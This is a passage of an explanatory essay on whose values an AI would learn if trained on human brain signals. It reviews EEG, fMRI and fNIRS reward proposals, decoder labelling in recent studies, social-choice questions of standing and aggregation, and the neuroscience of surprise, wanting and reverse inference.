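# Whose values an AI trained on human neural signals would learn, and how to decide whose brains count

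## How a brain recording becomes a training signal

Developers use human judgement to teach AI systems how to behave. They show people several outputs, ask which is better, and adjust the system until it produces more of what people picked. Some researchers now propose also using signals from people's brains, recorded while they look at what an AI did. They hope these signals carry information about people's values that their answers leave out. Even if they do, whose values the system learned would depend on whose brains were recorded, which instruments were used, and how the signals were combined.

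### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. The score is easy to supply in chess, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about divorce, so developers estimate the score from people's choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

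It begins with comparisons. A person reads two outputs written for the same prompt and picks the better one. The pick is a stated preference, meaning what someone says, rates or chooses when asked. From many such picks the developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would score an output. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives to output y in reply to prompt x. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

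P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The developers then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. People see almost none of these outputs, because the reward model scores them instead.

The score r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the output, not on who is judging. If 60 of 100 raters prefer one answer and 40 prefer the other, the reward model learns a score gap of about 0.4, a mild preference that possibly none of the raters holds. This pooling already happens without brain recordings, and training on brain data has the same problem.

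### What the instruments record

Three methods matter most here because researchers already use them widely and none needs surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the voltage produced by many nerve cells receiving signals at the same moment. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and oxygen, which rise where nerve cells have been working. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) also tracks blood oxygen, by shining light through the skull.

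| Method | Speed | Reach | Cost and comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Milliseconds | Cortex, poorly localised | Cheap, portable, wearable |
| fMRI | Seconds | Whole brain, finely localised | Expensive; the person lies still in a scanner |
| fNIRS | Samples faster than fMRI, but blood still takes seconds to respond | Surface of the cortex only | Mid-priced, portable, wearable |

The trade-off affects whose values a system could learn. Neuroscientists associate reward with the ventral striatum, a structure deep below the cortex, and value with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low at the front of the brain. Activity in these regions that tends to rise with how much a person values something is a valuation signal. Of the three methods, only fMRI is suited to recording both regions, but few people can sit through a scan and few laboratories can afford to use it at scale. A developer who wants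 thousands of participants will probably choose EEG and settle for signals measured at the scalp. The choice of machine therefore limits which responses are recorded, and from whom, before any ethical discussion begins.

### What a decoder does

A brain recording is a set of wavy lines or a stack of images. A decoder is a model trained to convert the recording into a score or a label, such as "liked this" or "saw a mistake". To train one, researchers collect many recordings, label each with the answer they treat as correct, and fit the decoder until it can predict the labels of recordings it wasn't trained on.

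*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021), a review of brain signals as feedback for learning machines, divides the process into acquisition, pre-processing and classification. Pre-processing is important because the signal of interest is mixed with other brain activity, artifacts and noise. The review's standard example is the error-related potential, a brief change in the brain's electrical activity after a person makes or sees what they take to be a mistake. It has a negative peak between 80 and 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive peak between 200 and 500. Poole and Lee averaged 185 trials from one volunteer to get a clean curve, with peaks near 250 and 350 milliseconds. A decoder that gives feedback on each action must infer the response from a single noisy trial.

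Such signals are attractive because people produce them without trying. Poole and Lee distinguish explicit feedback, such as pressing a button, from implicit feedback, such as a frown, and from intrinsic feedback, their term for biological signals that arise automatically and largely unconsciously. A person who watches a robot reach for the wrong cup need not report anything, but she also hasn't chosen to send a message. If the decoder outputs an 80% chance that she saw an error, the engineer decides to record this as disapproval. The output becomes a neural approval signal only after that decision. A neural approval signal is a number computed from brain activity and treated as a measure of how far someone approves of what an AI did.

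### Donoso's objective

Others have already proposed using such a number as a reward for AI systems. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a meeting on neurotechnology and AI alignment whose participants listed brain-computer interfaces "creating a reward signal" among six families of approach. Researchers have also tried the idea in robotics, and *Toward brain-trained humanoid robots* reviews experiments that used EEG reward and error signals to guide learning machines.

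For the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, the most explicit version comes from Maël Donoso. Donoso (2026), in *Human brain data*, argues that brain recordings are scarce and valuable, and that developers could reserve them for the steps of training where they would help most. One such step is the rating session. Donoso calls his extension of it "reinforcement learning from human brain". People would evaluate outputs as they do now, while an EEG headset or a scanner recorded them, and training would aim to maximise

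J = E[r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Here x is a prompt from a training collection and y is an output the AI generates in reply. Training changes π(y|x), the probability that the current AI answers x with y. E means the average over prompts and outputs, so J is the average total score. The term r(x, y) is the ordinary reward model, built from stated preferences. The new term, B(x, y), is a single number derived from a valuation signal for that prompt and output. The weight α sets how much B counts.

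The last term penalizes the AI for drifting away from π_ref, a fixed reference version of the AI that is usually a copy from before this stage of training. The logarithm grows as the AI makes an output more likely than the reference did, and the weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include this term because a reward model is only an approximation, and an AI trained to maximize the score without this penalty will find odd outputs that the reward model overrates. If α is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

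As an invented example of how α works, suppose a long answer has r = 1.4 and B = −0.2, and a short answer has r = 1.0 and B = 0.8. The long answer scores higher on ratings alone, but with α = 0.5 the totals are 1.3 for the long answer and 1.4 for the short one. The order flips at α = 0.4. Small gaps between totals can have a large effect on behaviour, because the policy that maximises J multiplies the reference odds between two outputs by e raised to the gap divided by β. With β = 0.1, and the two answers equally likely at the start, the fully trained AI would prefer the long answer by about 55 to 1 when α is zero and the short one by about 2.7 to 1 when α is 0.5.

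If the decoder reports B on a scale ten times as wide, the flip comes at α = 0.04. So α both converts units and sets how much a brain response can count against what people said. A developer could tune α by experiment, picking the value that gives the best results, but would first have to choose how to measure "best". Choosing later ratings as the measure would already favor stated preference over brain responses.

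Donoso allows B to be either recorded or predicted. For most of training it would have to be predicted by another model fitted to the available recordings, since the AI generates far more outputs than anyone could watch from inside a scanner. Such predictors are already being developed for other purposes. Fondation Rothschild (2026), a hospital foundation in Paris, announced a project to train a model on human neural activity and "predict brain responses to new stimuli without requiring new physical examinations". This is an aim stated in a press release, not a result. If the project succeeds, B could describe the response of someone who never saw the output, and it would reflect the brains of the people whose recordings were used to fit the predictor. Training would also reward outputs for which the predictor overestimates B.

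The proposal is theoretical. Donoso reports no AI trained with this objective, so nobody yet knows whether the extra term would improve anything. He does not assume that existing brain datasets are large enough, and he expects dedicated experiments to come first. He also works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, which gives him a professional stake in brain data proving useful. None of this counts against the formula, which is a modest addition to a standard one.

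### The choices inside B

B(x, y), like r(x, y), has no place for a person. Yet every recording comes from one. Spelled out for n people, the term would look something like this:

B(x, y) = A(g₁(d(s₁)), …, gₙ(d(sₙ)))

Each s is one person's recording while they evaluate y, d is the decoder, each g rescales one person's score, and A combines the results into one number. Donoso assumes suitable pre-processing and normalisation (rescaling each person's signal before comparing or adding the signals) and then treats B as given. That is reasonable in a paper about training methods, but it leaves out the part that matters for whose values the AI learns.

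Someone has to decide whom to record and which response to read. The choice of people would matter less if brain data reach mechanisms common to all humans, as Donoso suggests they may, but that claim needs evidence. The choice of response matters because an error-related potential and a valuation signal are different things, and a person may show one without the other. This choice can also change after the recording is made. Donoso considers it an advantage of brain recordings that future discoveries may reveal new signals in old data, so researchers might read a response from a volunteer's recording in ten years that no one could identify when she signed the form.

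Decoders trained on different labels, such as "the robot moved the wrong way" and "I would choose this again", may both produce a number between 0 and 1, but the numbers mean different things. The signals also need to be rescaled. Otherwise, a person whose signal swings widely will dominate a plain average, for reasons that may have to do with skull thickness or the fit of a headset. The aggregation rule A then turns many people's approvals into one ranking or one reward. Averaging is the obvious rule, but it is still a choice. Donoso mentions that confidence signals could be used to weight people's ratings by reliability. This sounds like quality control, but it is also a choice about aggregation, because it would give confident raters more say than hesitant ones.

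Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, named these decisions before anyone wrote down this objective. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) draws on social choice, the study of how to derive a group decision from individual views, to examine AI systems meant to act on society's combined ethical views. Baum argues that any such system needs three sets of decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are), and aggregation (how to merge the findings into the single view that guides the AI).

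Baum lists brain imaging as one way to measure people's values, alongside voting, buying and selling, surveys and the observation of behaviour. These methods can give different results for the same person. His example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save fuel, and either result could be taken as her true view. A brain recording would add a third result without showing which of the three is right. To illustrate the problem of combining many people's values, he cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever wrote to it. A vocal minority wrote the most and taught it obscenities, although many people didn't want it to learn them.

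The division into standing, measurement and aggregation does not quite fit the brain pipeline. Recording someone does not necessarily give them standing, because a volunteer's data may help to calibrate a decoder without her approval ever entering the reward. A predicted B might also represent people no one recorded. Rescaling falls between measurement and aggregation. Baum notes that counting the strength of views, and not only their order, makes both harder, since one must first measure strength and then compare it between people.

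Baum argues that designers cannot leave all these choices to the people concerned or to the AI. A process may revise its own rules, but its initial set-up determines how it does so. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites Baum on this point and likewise concludes that social choice procedures seem unable to settle questions of standing, measurement and aggregation. The argument shows that somebody must make a first choice, but not that this choice cannot be corrected later, as the exclusion of women from voting was. Baum also grants that consulting people can reduce how far designers impose their own views.

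Consultation cannot remove the designers' part in moral decisions. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that pooling people's views relocates these decisions, "often opaquely". In a system built on brain signals, some of them would be made in the pre-processing code, for example in a line that rescales each participant's signal to the same spread, which looks like a routine technical step.

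## How the decoder's labels decide what counts as approval

A decoder learns to identify approval from the labels that researchers attach to brain recordings. Suppose a laboratory records people watching a robot lay a table, and labels a recording "approves" whenever the robot puts the fork on the left. Given enough recordings, the decoder will learn to detect whatever brain activity tends to occur when the fork is on the left. Even if a volunteer dislikes the whole place setting, the laboratory still labels that recording "approves", and training corrects the decoder whenever its output differs from the label.

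A decoder trained in the usual way estimates P(L = 1 | s), the probability that the label L is 1 given the recording s. The recording comes from the volunteer, but in several of the experiments so far the label came from someone else.

### Sentiment in place of preference

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, trained a language model on preferences decoded from EEG, and they believe they were the first to test this as a substitute for ordinary human ratings. They used existing public recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The sentences came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which labels 140 of them positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative. The readers were asked to infer the sentiment of each sentence, not to say whether they liked or agreed with it.

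To turn this into preference data, Harada and Oseki stipulated that a positive sentence is preferred to a neutral or negative one. They split the sentences into ten groups, trained the decoder on nine, and had it judge every pair of a positive and a non-positive sentence in the tenth. They repeated this until each group had been the test group. This gave 3,640 pairs, which is exactly the total for ten groups of 14 positive and 26 other sentences. Each pair therefore received one verdict rather than one for each of the 12 readers, so the data could not show disagreement between readers.

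The decoder was itself a language model, Llama-3-8B. It took in the words of a sentence together with EEG features recorded as people read each word, and it produced a score. For each training pair, the procedure minimised

log(1 + e^−[score(chosen) − score(rejected)])

This is the negative logarithm of the preference probability in an ordinary reward model. The only change is that "chosen" now means "labelled positive in the treebank" rather than "picked by a person".

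From the text alone, the decoder ranked 79.3% of pairs correctly. With EEG it reached 82.9%, and with random numbers in place of EEG it fell to 75.4%. A second version of Llama gave 79.1%, 81.6% and 77.4%. So the recordings probably carried some information about the label, though the gain over plain text is small. But when readers try to work out whether a review is favourable, their brain activity will differ between favourable and unfavourable reviews, which could produce the whole gain even if no reader had any preference. The scoring also works against individual taste, because a decoder would lose accuracy if it ranked a savage review higher for a reader who loved it and whose EEG showed it.

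Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's labels to train GPT-2-large, a small, old language model. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without building a separate reward model. They tested the trained model by giving it the first ten words of neutral and negative review sentences and letting it continue. One reviewer had begun by asking whether we really need a 77-minute film to tell us something, and had gone on to complain. The trained model instead followed the opening with "Absolutely!" and praised the film. It often completed negative openings with praise.

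This worked as sentiment control, but it would be absurd to treat it as a record of what 12 people value, since a person who wants help finishing a harsh review does not want it turned into praise. EEG-based training did about as well as training on human feedback, but that is no evidence that EEG captures preference, because every version of the experiment aimed at positivity. The human feedback consisted of sentiment ratings, which existed for only 47 of the sentences, and GPT-4o judged the results by picking the more positive text.

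Harada and Oseki acknowledge much of this. They call the mismatch between the readers' task and the training goal a disadvantage, and they chose sentiment because it is a standard test for preference methods. But their result doesn't support calling the decoder's outputs the readers' preferences.

### Labels from a rule about good performance

In games and robotics, the label usually records whether the machine did well by the experimenters' measure. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2026) recorded fNIRS from 25 people during three tasks: a robot arm moving a block and the games Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird. In the conditions where people watched, a program began by performing well, but the experimenters' software could randomly switch it into a failing state for the rest of the episode. The experimenters labeled each action after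 the switch by how badly the program was then performing.

In the two games, the software made the program fail by taking the probability of its best action and giving it to its least likely one. If the program would have chosen among three moves with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the altered version chose with probabilities 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Santaniello and colleagues also computed a continuous label. For the robot arm it was

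E(t) = (1/10) Σₖ ‖πₖ(zₜ) − aₜ‖

Here aₜ is the action taken at time t, πₖ(zₜ) is what the k-th of ten near-optimal programs would have done in the same situation zₜ, and the bars mean ordinary distance. Nothing in the formula depends on the person wearing the headband. In other conditions, participants steered the agent themselves, and Santaniello and colleagues labelled their play the same way. A participant who enjoyed a long, looping route to the landing site could have had her own choices marked as errors.

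They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the decoder's detections that were right with the share of real cases it caught.

| Decoder trained and tested on | Good or poor play | Three levels of play |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| One person | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The same group of people | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| A group, then a new person | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| A group, then a new person after fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.41 |

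The last two rows are averages over the six conditions in Santaniello and colleagues' table. Santaniello and colleagues report that fine-tuning, or further training on the new person's data, improved scores by 17% for two levels and 41% for three. These are relative gains on scores that began at or below chance, and the first is nearer 13% when calculated from the averages in the table.

Fine-tuning the decoder on an individual didn't teach it her values, because the labels still came from the failure schedule. From about a fifth of her recordings, the decoder could learn how her blood flow changed when play got worse, but not whether she minded. Participants also described watching Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird as "boring", but the labels didn't record that evaluation.

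Santaniello and colleagues have not yet trained an agent on these signals, but Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They trained their decoder on a public EEG dataset in which 12 people watched a real robot that sometimes did something unexpected. Each recording was labeled according to whether the robot had made an error in that trial. From a recording, the decoder estimated p, the probability of an error-related potential. The arm received 1 − p as a reward, combined with rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

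Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of test runs. It succeeded in 54% with a detailed reward designed by hand, and never succeeded with only a reward for success and a penalty for collisions. Kim and colleagues call the first two results comparable, which is generous, but success varied so much between runs that the gap is hard to interpret.

A follow-up study, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), varied the weight α given to the neural reward. The arm received the task reward plus α(0.5 − p), where p is the decoder's estimated probability of an error, so a recording with even odds of an error added nothing. The arm succeeded in 22% of runs with α at zero. Success peaked at 37% with α = 0.3 and dropped to 14% with α = 0.5. The earlier study got its best results with its highest weight, 0.7, so there is no sign yet of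 a weight that works well in general. Success varied widely between runs in both studies.

The 12 people in the dataset never saw the simulated arm. In both studies the researchers replayed old recordings while the arm moved, and neither paper explains how they matched a recording to what the arm had just done. If the simulator supplied an "error" recording whenever the arm made a mistake, then the simulator's definition of a mistake determined the reward, and the recordings only added decoding errors. If the recordings ran in their original order, the reward was unrelated to the arm's behaviour, and something else must explain the improvement. Either way, the arm did not learn what those 12 people thought of it. Kim and colleagues describe the feedback as a way for the robot to infer people's unspoken preference for routes that keep clear of obstacles, though nobody in the experiment had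 an opportunity to express that preference.

### Labels from the person being recorded

An obvious fix is to ask the person wearing the headset for the label. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* with ten people, who each viewed 130 computer-generated images. Participants read each prompt, saw the image made from it, and rated the image "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied" twice in a row. The researchers dropped trials where the two ratings differed. Their best decoder predicted the rating with 80.68% accuracy from EEG recorded before the participant pressed the button to give it, compared with 50% for guessing.

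These labels come from the participants, but what they express depends on what the participants were asked to judge. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, and many tested whether an image generator could follow instructions, such as drawing seven ice cubes and three coins. A participant who pressed "Unsatisfied" on seeing six ice cubes was checking the image against instructions someone else had written. Other prompts tested aesthetics, but the decoder learned the same label for both kinds of judgment. Dropping inconsistent trials makes the labels cleaner, but it also leaves the decoder with no training examples of people who were undecided.

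Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to steer image generation without retraining any image model. When the decoder estimated less than a 50% chance that the viewer was satisfied, a multimodal language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt to generate a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that participants found satisfactory rose from about 65% on the first attempt to 92% after this process. Because the brain signal determined only whether to continue, while the language model identified the faults and how to fix them, the model's standards shaped the result at least as much as the viewer's.

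The study also compared its results only with the first image. A system that rewrote the prompt several times without using the EEG might have improved the image just as much. Zhang and colleagues argue that steady improvement over successive rounds shows that the EEG gave useful direction, but repeated criticism by a capable language model would also produce steady improvement. A control group with a fixed number of rewrites made without the EEG would show whether the EEG helped.

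Zhang and colleagues want to help people who cannot speak or press buttons, such as some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. This is a good reason to want such a system, but the training data come from healthy people pressing buttons, and the study recorded nobody who had lost every means of answering. Someone in that position cannot label her own recordings, so she would have to rely on a decoder fitted to other people's answers, or on labels she gave before she lost the ability.

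A virtual reality study, *Neuroadaptive haptics* (2025), compared ratings with brain signals. Fourteen people picked up virtual objects under four combinations of colour change, sound and vibration. After each of 140 trials, they moved a slider to rate how consistent the experience seemed with the real world. The researchers trained a decoder on those ratings. A learning program then tried to find the best of the four combinations for each person, using the slider in one block and the decoder's output in another.

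The decoder reached a mean F1 score of 0.8, but the program was unstable in both blocks, and only eight people had usable data for this part. So the study gives little reason to favour either source. It also shows how easily a label's meaning can shift, because the researchers aimed to tune the experience to people's preferences but the slider measured realism. A person might well prefer a virtual world where objects make a satisfying noise that no real object makes.

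*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* (2026) recorded EEG from 21 people while they judged pairs of answers from models that handle both images and text. The EEG contained some information about which answer was preferred, especially when the preference labels came from humans rather than an AI. One would expect this if the recordings reflect human judgement and not just some property of the answers that any annotator would notice. Real EEG did better than random noise, but adding it to existing reward models did not yet improve on those models alone.

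### Whether brains only confirm the label

It is tempting to conclude that all these systems learn the label-giver's standard, with brains supplying a noisy confirmation. When a rule about the output fixes the label, a short calculation supports this. Write ℓ(y) for the label of output y, either 0 or 1. A perfect decoder would return ℓ(y) every time, and the developer could have computed ℓ(y) without recording anybody. Now suppose the decoder is right with probability q and its mistakes fall at random. The average neural approval signal for y is then

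E[B | y] = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)ℓ(y)

With q = 0.83, the average is 0.83 for outputs labelled good and 0.17 for outputs labelled bad. The decoder's mistakes narrow the gap but leave the labels' ranking unchanged. Recording more people averages out these mistakes and brings the result closer to the labelling rule. On these assumptions, a larger and more diverse group of volunteers would not change whose values the AI learned.

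But the decoder's mistakes may not be random. Perhaps readers respond to a witty negative review much as they respond to praise, so the decoder scores it too high. The readers' neural responses would then have moved the reward away from the label. This might reflect their taste, or something irrelevant, such as the effort of reading long words. An accuracy score cannot distinguish the two because it counts both as errors. Researchers could ask the readers afterwards which review they preferred, and check whether the decoder's supposed mistakes predict the answers better than the label does. They would learn more about whose values the system learns from this test than from a few extra points of accuracy.

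Older work on games provides a better objection. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded five people silently watching a program play three simple games: moving a cursor towards a target, catching a falling egg with a cart, and finding its way through a maze. The researchers trained a decoder for error-related potentials on labelled examples from a game where they knew the right moves, then applied it to a different game without retraining. They report that this feedback made the program learn 2.25 times faster.

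In the new game, experimenters do not label which moves are mistakes. If an observer misread the maze and mistook a correct turn for an error, a working decoder would report an error, and the reward would reflect the observer's mistaken judgment. Such a system can therefore do more than reproduce its labels. The decoder learned from the labels which type of response to look for, but the observer's understanding of the maze determined when that response occurred.

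It is unclear how far this supports the idea of learning people's values, because the response still indicates only something narrow, roughly whether a move looked like a mistake given the goal. In these games everyone accepts the goal, and Xu and colleagues build this into their method by treating the feedback as if it came from a player following what humans understand to be the best strategy. Observers who all want the program to reach the exit will differ only through inattention or misunderstanding. Testing whether the method can pick up different values would require a task where observers want different things, such as watching a robot that can tidy a room quickly or carefully.

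Labels determine what a decoder predicts. The people recorded can influence its predictions once it runs on material that nobody has labelled, but they can't change what it is predicting. If the labels marked whether a review was positive, more brain data won't make the decoder predict whether the person recorded wants something.

Personal labels, like those of Zhang and colleagues, avoid the objection that they impose someone else's standard, but they create a problem for Donoso's objective, which adds a brain term B to a reward r built from stated preferences. The brain term is worth adding to r only if it contains something that ratings leave out, and a decoder trained on ratings learns to ignore whatever in the recording does not help predict them. If it did this perfectly, B would equal the person's rating. In the simplest case, where r is that same rating, the total r + αB would become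 (1 + α)r, which only gives the same opinion more weight. Such a decoder could still save people the work of answering. It might also recover some information about how strongly the person felt, since it outputs a probability where the person gave only a yes or no. But an output of 0.95 may mean that she was delighted or just that her signal was clear.

### What other designs would assume

One alternative is to collect better labels by asking people the next day, after they have had time to check an output's facts and hear objections, whether they still approve of it. Their answers would be closer to endorsement, meaning approval that a person gives on reflection and would take responsibility for. The decoder would then learn to predict these later answers from the brain's first response. Zhang and colleagues did collect a second rating, but it came moments after the first and served to filter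 out inconsistent answers.

This design assumes that the first response contains information about the later verdict, which may not be true. If a person changes her mind about a medical answer because she discovers the next day that a dosage was wrong, her brain activity while reading it may not have reflected the problem. A decoder could still do well on average by learning which answers people usually still approve of after reflection, but it would fail in the cases where reflection changes the outcome, which are the ones that justify the extra effort. The design also leaves the researchers to decide how long people reflect, what they hear in the meantime, and how the final question is worded. Once the researchers have the considered verdicts, they could train an ordinary reward model on them. Brain recordings would be useful only if they let the developer extend those verdicts to many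 more outputs at lower cost, or more accurately, than a model working from the text alone.

Developers could also avoid labelling each recording, but they would still need some labels. A computer can group recordings by similarity without being told what they mean, but this doesn't show what each group represents. A group might correspond to approval, to surprise, or to volunteers having had coffee that morning. Someone would have to decide which group to reward, presumably by checking what people said or did during those recordings. Those words and actions would then serve as labels, and although there would be fewer of them, they would have just as much influence on what counts as approval.

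A developer could instead read a valuation signal directly, for example by treating higher activity in the ventral striatum as higher approval. This avoids fitting a decoder to the opinions of the people being recorded, but it relies on earlier experiments in which scientists compared activity in that region with rewards people received or choices they made. Those rewards and choices therefore act as indirect labels. A developer who uses this signal to judge a chatbot's advice about a divorce assumes that the link found in those experiments also holds for such advice, and for people who weren't in the experiments.

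## What a neural response measures, and where it differs from what people say

A woman wearing an EEG cap reads a chatbot's advice about her pension, and the signal jumps. The advice may have surprised her or caught her attention. She may want to read on without enjoying it, enjoy it, expect it to save her money, or think it unfair to her younger colleagues. All of these can change brain activity, so a developer who counts the jump as approval is guessing at its cause.

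### Surprise and disappointment

Researchers have long disagreed about one such jump, involving the feedback-related negativity. This is a dip in voltage at the front and centre of the scalp that peaks between 230 and 330 milliseconds after a person learns how a guess or gamble turned out. It is closely related to the error-related potentials in the robot experiments but is not the same response, so findings about one may not fully apply to the other.

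The dip could reflect disappointment or surprise. Let E be the outcome a person expected and O the outcome they got, both on a scale where higher is better. The signed prediction error, O − E, is negative when things turn out worse than expected. The unsigned prediction error, |O − E|, grows with any surprise, pleasant or unpleasant. *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* links the signed error to an outcome's value and the unsigned error to its salience, or how much it stands out. Researchers have found nerve cells that track each error, so the brain probably computes both.

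*Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* describes the common view that the dip gets deeper the further an outcome falls short of expectation, and shallower when the outcome is better than expected. If this view is right, a decoder for the dip would detect disappointment, which is at least close to disapproval.

Pain is a good test because people welcome its absence. In 2013, Deborah Talmi and colleagues reported that when people learned that an expected pain wasn't coming, their EEG showed a dip like the one that follows losing money. *Neural Mechanisms of Attentional Switching Between Pain and a Visual Illusion Task* summarises this result and adds that the salience of the missing pain seems to contribute to the dip whether or not the news is pleasant.

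Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, found a similar pattern with wins and losses. The dip was larger when a reward or a loss failed to arrive than when it arrived. They suggest that the response reflects whether an outcome is more or less than expected, not whether it is better or worse. *Electrophysiological correlates of prediction formation* (2019) reports a larger dip for any feedback that contradicted the prediction, with no difference between rewards and punishments. Brain activity did differ between the two in the delay before the feedback, so the EEG held some information about good and bad outside the dip.

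In *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016) described the mechanism as still under dispute. In *Reward prediction error in the ERP following unconditioned aversive stimuli*, Stewardson and Sambrook (2021) pointed out that very few experiments had measured the response to something unpleasant in itself, such as an electric shock, rather than to a cue that stands for it.

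Suppose the woman expects advice worth 5 out of 10. Excellent advice worth 9 and poor advice worth 1 both give an unsigned error of 4. If the dip reflects surprise, and the developer penalises the AI whenever the decoder finds a dip, the AI will learn to give her the mediocre advice she expected.

The signed error puts the 9 above the 1, but it doesn't measure how good she thinks the advice is. If two people both consider an answer worth 5, but one expected 8 and the other expected 3, their errors are −3 and +2. The second person would seem to approve more. *Human striatum is differentially activated by delayed, omitted, and immediate registering feedback* reports an example of this dependence, in which neutral feedback produced as large a dip as bad feedback when people expected good feedback. Expectations also change over time, so if an AI improves and its users come to expect better answers,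 their prediction errors shrink towards zero. A developer could correct for this by adding E back in, but would need to learn E from some other source, probably by asking.

In the games that Xu and colleagues used, a decoder that detected only surprise would do well, because when everyone knows the right route through a maze, an unexpected move is nearly always a mistake. Success in these games is therefore weak evidence that a decoder would work for chatbots, which people often value for telling them something they didn't expect.

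### Wanting, liking and expected value

Valuation signals in fMRI look more promising because researchers identified them by looking for activity that rises with value. But "value" also covers more than one thing. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, argues that the brain processes wanting something and liking it separately.

Berridge's evidence comes largely from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists had thought produced pleasure, stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. But they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar in their mouths. Rodents with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food without seeming to enjoy it more. Berridge concludes that dopamine drives wanting, which he calls incentive salience, and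 that liking depends on other chemistry. Similarly, people with addictions often describe craving a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

The ventral striatum plays a part in both liking and wanting. In rats, small sites inside it can increase liking, while dopamine acting across a wider area increases wanting. An fMRI scan divides the brain into cubes a few millimetres wide and averages the signal within each, which makes the two hard to separate. A video feed that people keep watching but later wish they had stopped watching could therefore score very well on a signal from this region.

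The ventromedial prefrontal cortex seems to track something closer to expected value, or how good a person expects an option to be. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of food and physical activity decision-making in male adolescents* (2023), activity there rose with how strongly boys said they wanted to eat a food or do an exercise, so the neural response matched what they said. This relation can also change with what people are thinking about. *Calorie information and dieting status modulate reward and control activation* (2018) reports that activity in the reward system followed people's food preferences more closely when the pictures came without calorie counts. The evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.04), but if the difference is real, the same amount of activity can correspond to different strengths of preference depending on what else is on the screen.

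Moral judgement is harder to distinguish from other kinds of valuation. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (Khaw, Grab and colleagues, 2015) lists studies that found valuation signals when people gave to charity or made simple ethical decisions, and others that found them when people considered food. Some neuroscientists have proposed that every human valuation shows up in these two regions. If they are right, a developer could capture every kind of valuation with a single measurement, but activity there couldn't show whether the woman thinks the pension advice is fair or just expects to profit from it.

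### Inferring a mental state from an active region

In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack gave what became the standard account of this problem, which he called reverse inference. Experimenters show that a mental state activates a region. Someone then sees the region active and concludes that the person is in that state. Whether this is safe depends on how often the region is active without the state. Write M for "she approves" and A for "the region is active":

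P(M | A) = P(A | M)P(M) / [P(A | M)P(M) + P(A | not M)P(not M)]

Suppose the region is active in 80% of cases where she approves and 40% of cases where she doesn't. If she approves of half the outputs, there is a 67% chance that she approves when the region is active. If she approves of only one in five, the chance is 33%, so most of the approvals the developer records are false. A region that responds to snacks, charity and ethical choices will often be active for reasons other than approval.

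Decoders offer a way around this problem, and Poldrack himself later recommended them as a sounder basis for such inferences. Researchers count how often a decoder is right about new recordings, rather than arguing from what a region usually does. This estimates the chance of M directly, at least for people and material like those in the test. The approach is a good one, but a high test score can still be misleading.

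In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) scanned people looking at snacks and tried to predict which snacks they would choose. Their first ten participants chose between 200 pairs drawn from 100 snacks, so the same snack came up repeatedly, and the decoder predicted well over 80% of the choices correctly. Smith and colleagues thought this was too good to be true and worked out why. A scan has about 45,000 usable measurement points, and by chance one may be active only for pretzels and another only for raisins. If the training choices show that someone prefers pretzels to crisps and crisps to raisins, the decoder can give the pretzel point a high weight and the raisin point a low one. It will then correctly predict that she chooses pretzels over raisins, because it has identified the snacks without detecting how much she wants either of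 them.

### Predicting choices from a scan

For the next 17 participants, each snack appeared in only one pair, so the decoder could no longer succeed this way. They came in hungry and looked at each of the 100 snacks three times in the scanner. They knew they would have to eat some of one food at the end, but not that they would be choosing between snacks. After leaving the scanner, they chose one snack from each of 50 pairs. Smith and colleagues trained the decoder on 48 pairs, used it to predict the choices in the other two, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every pair.

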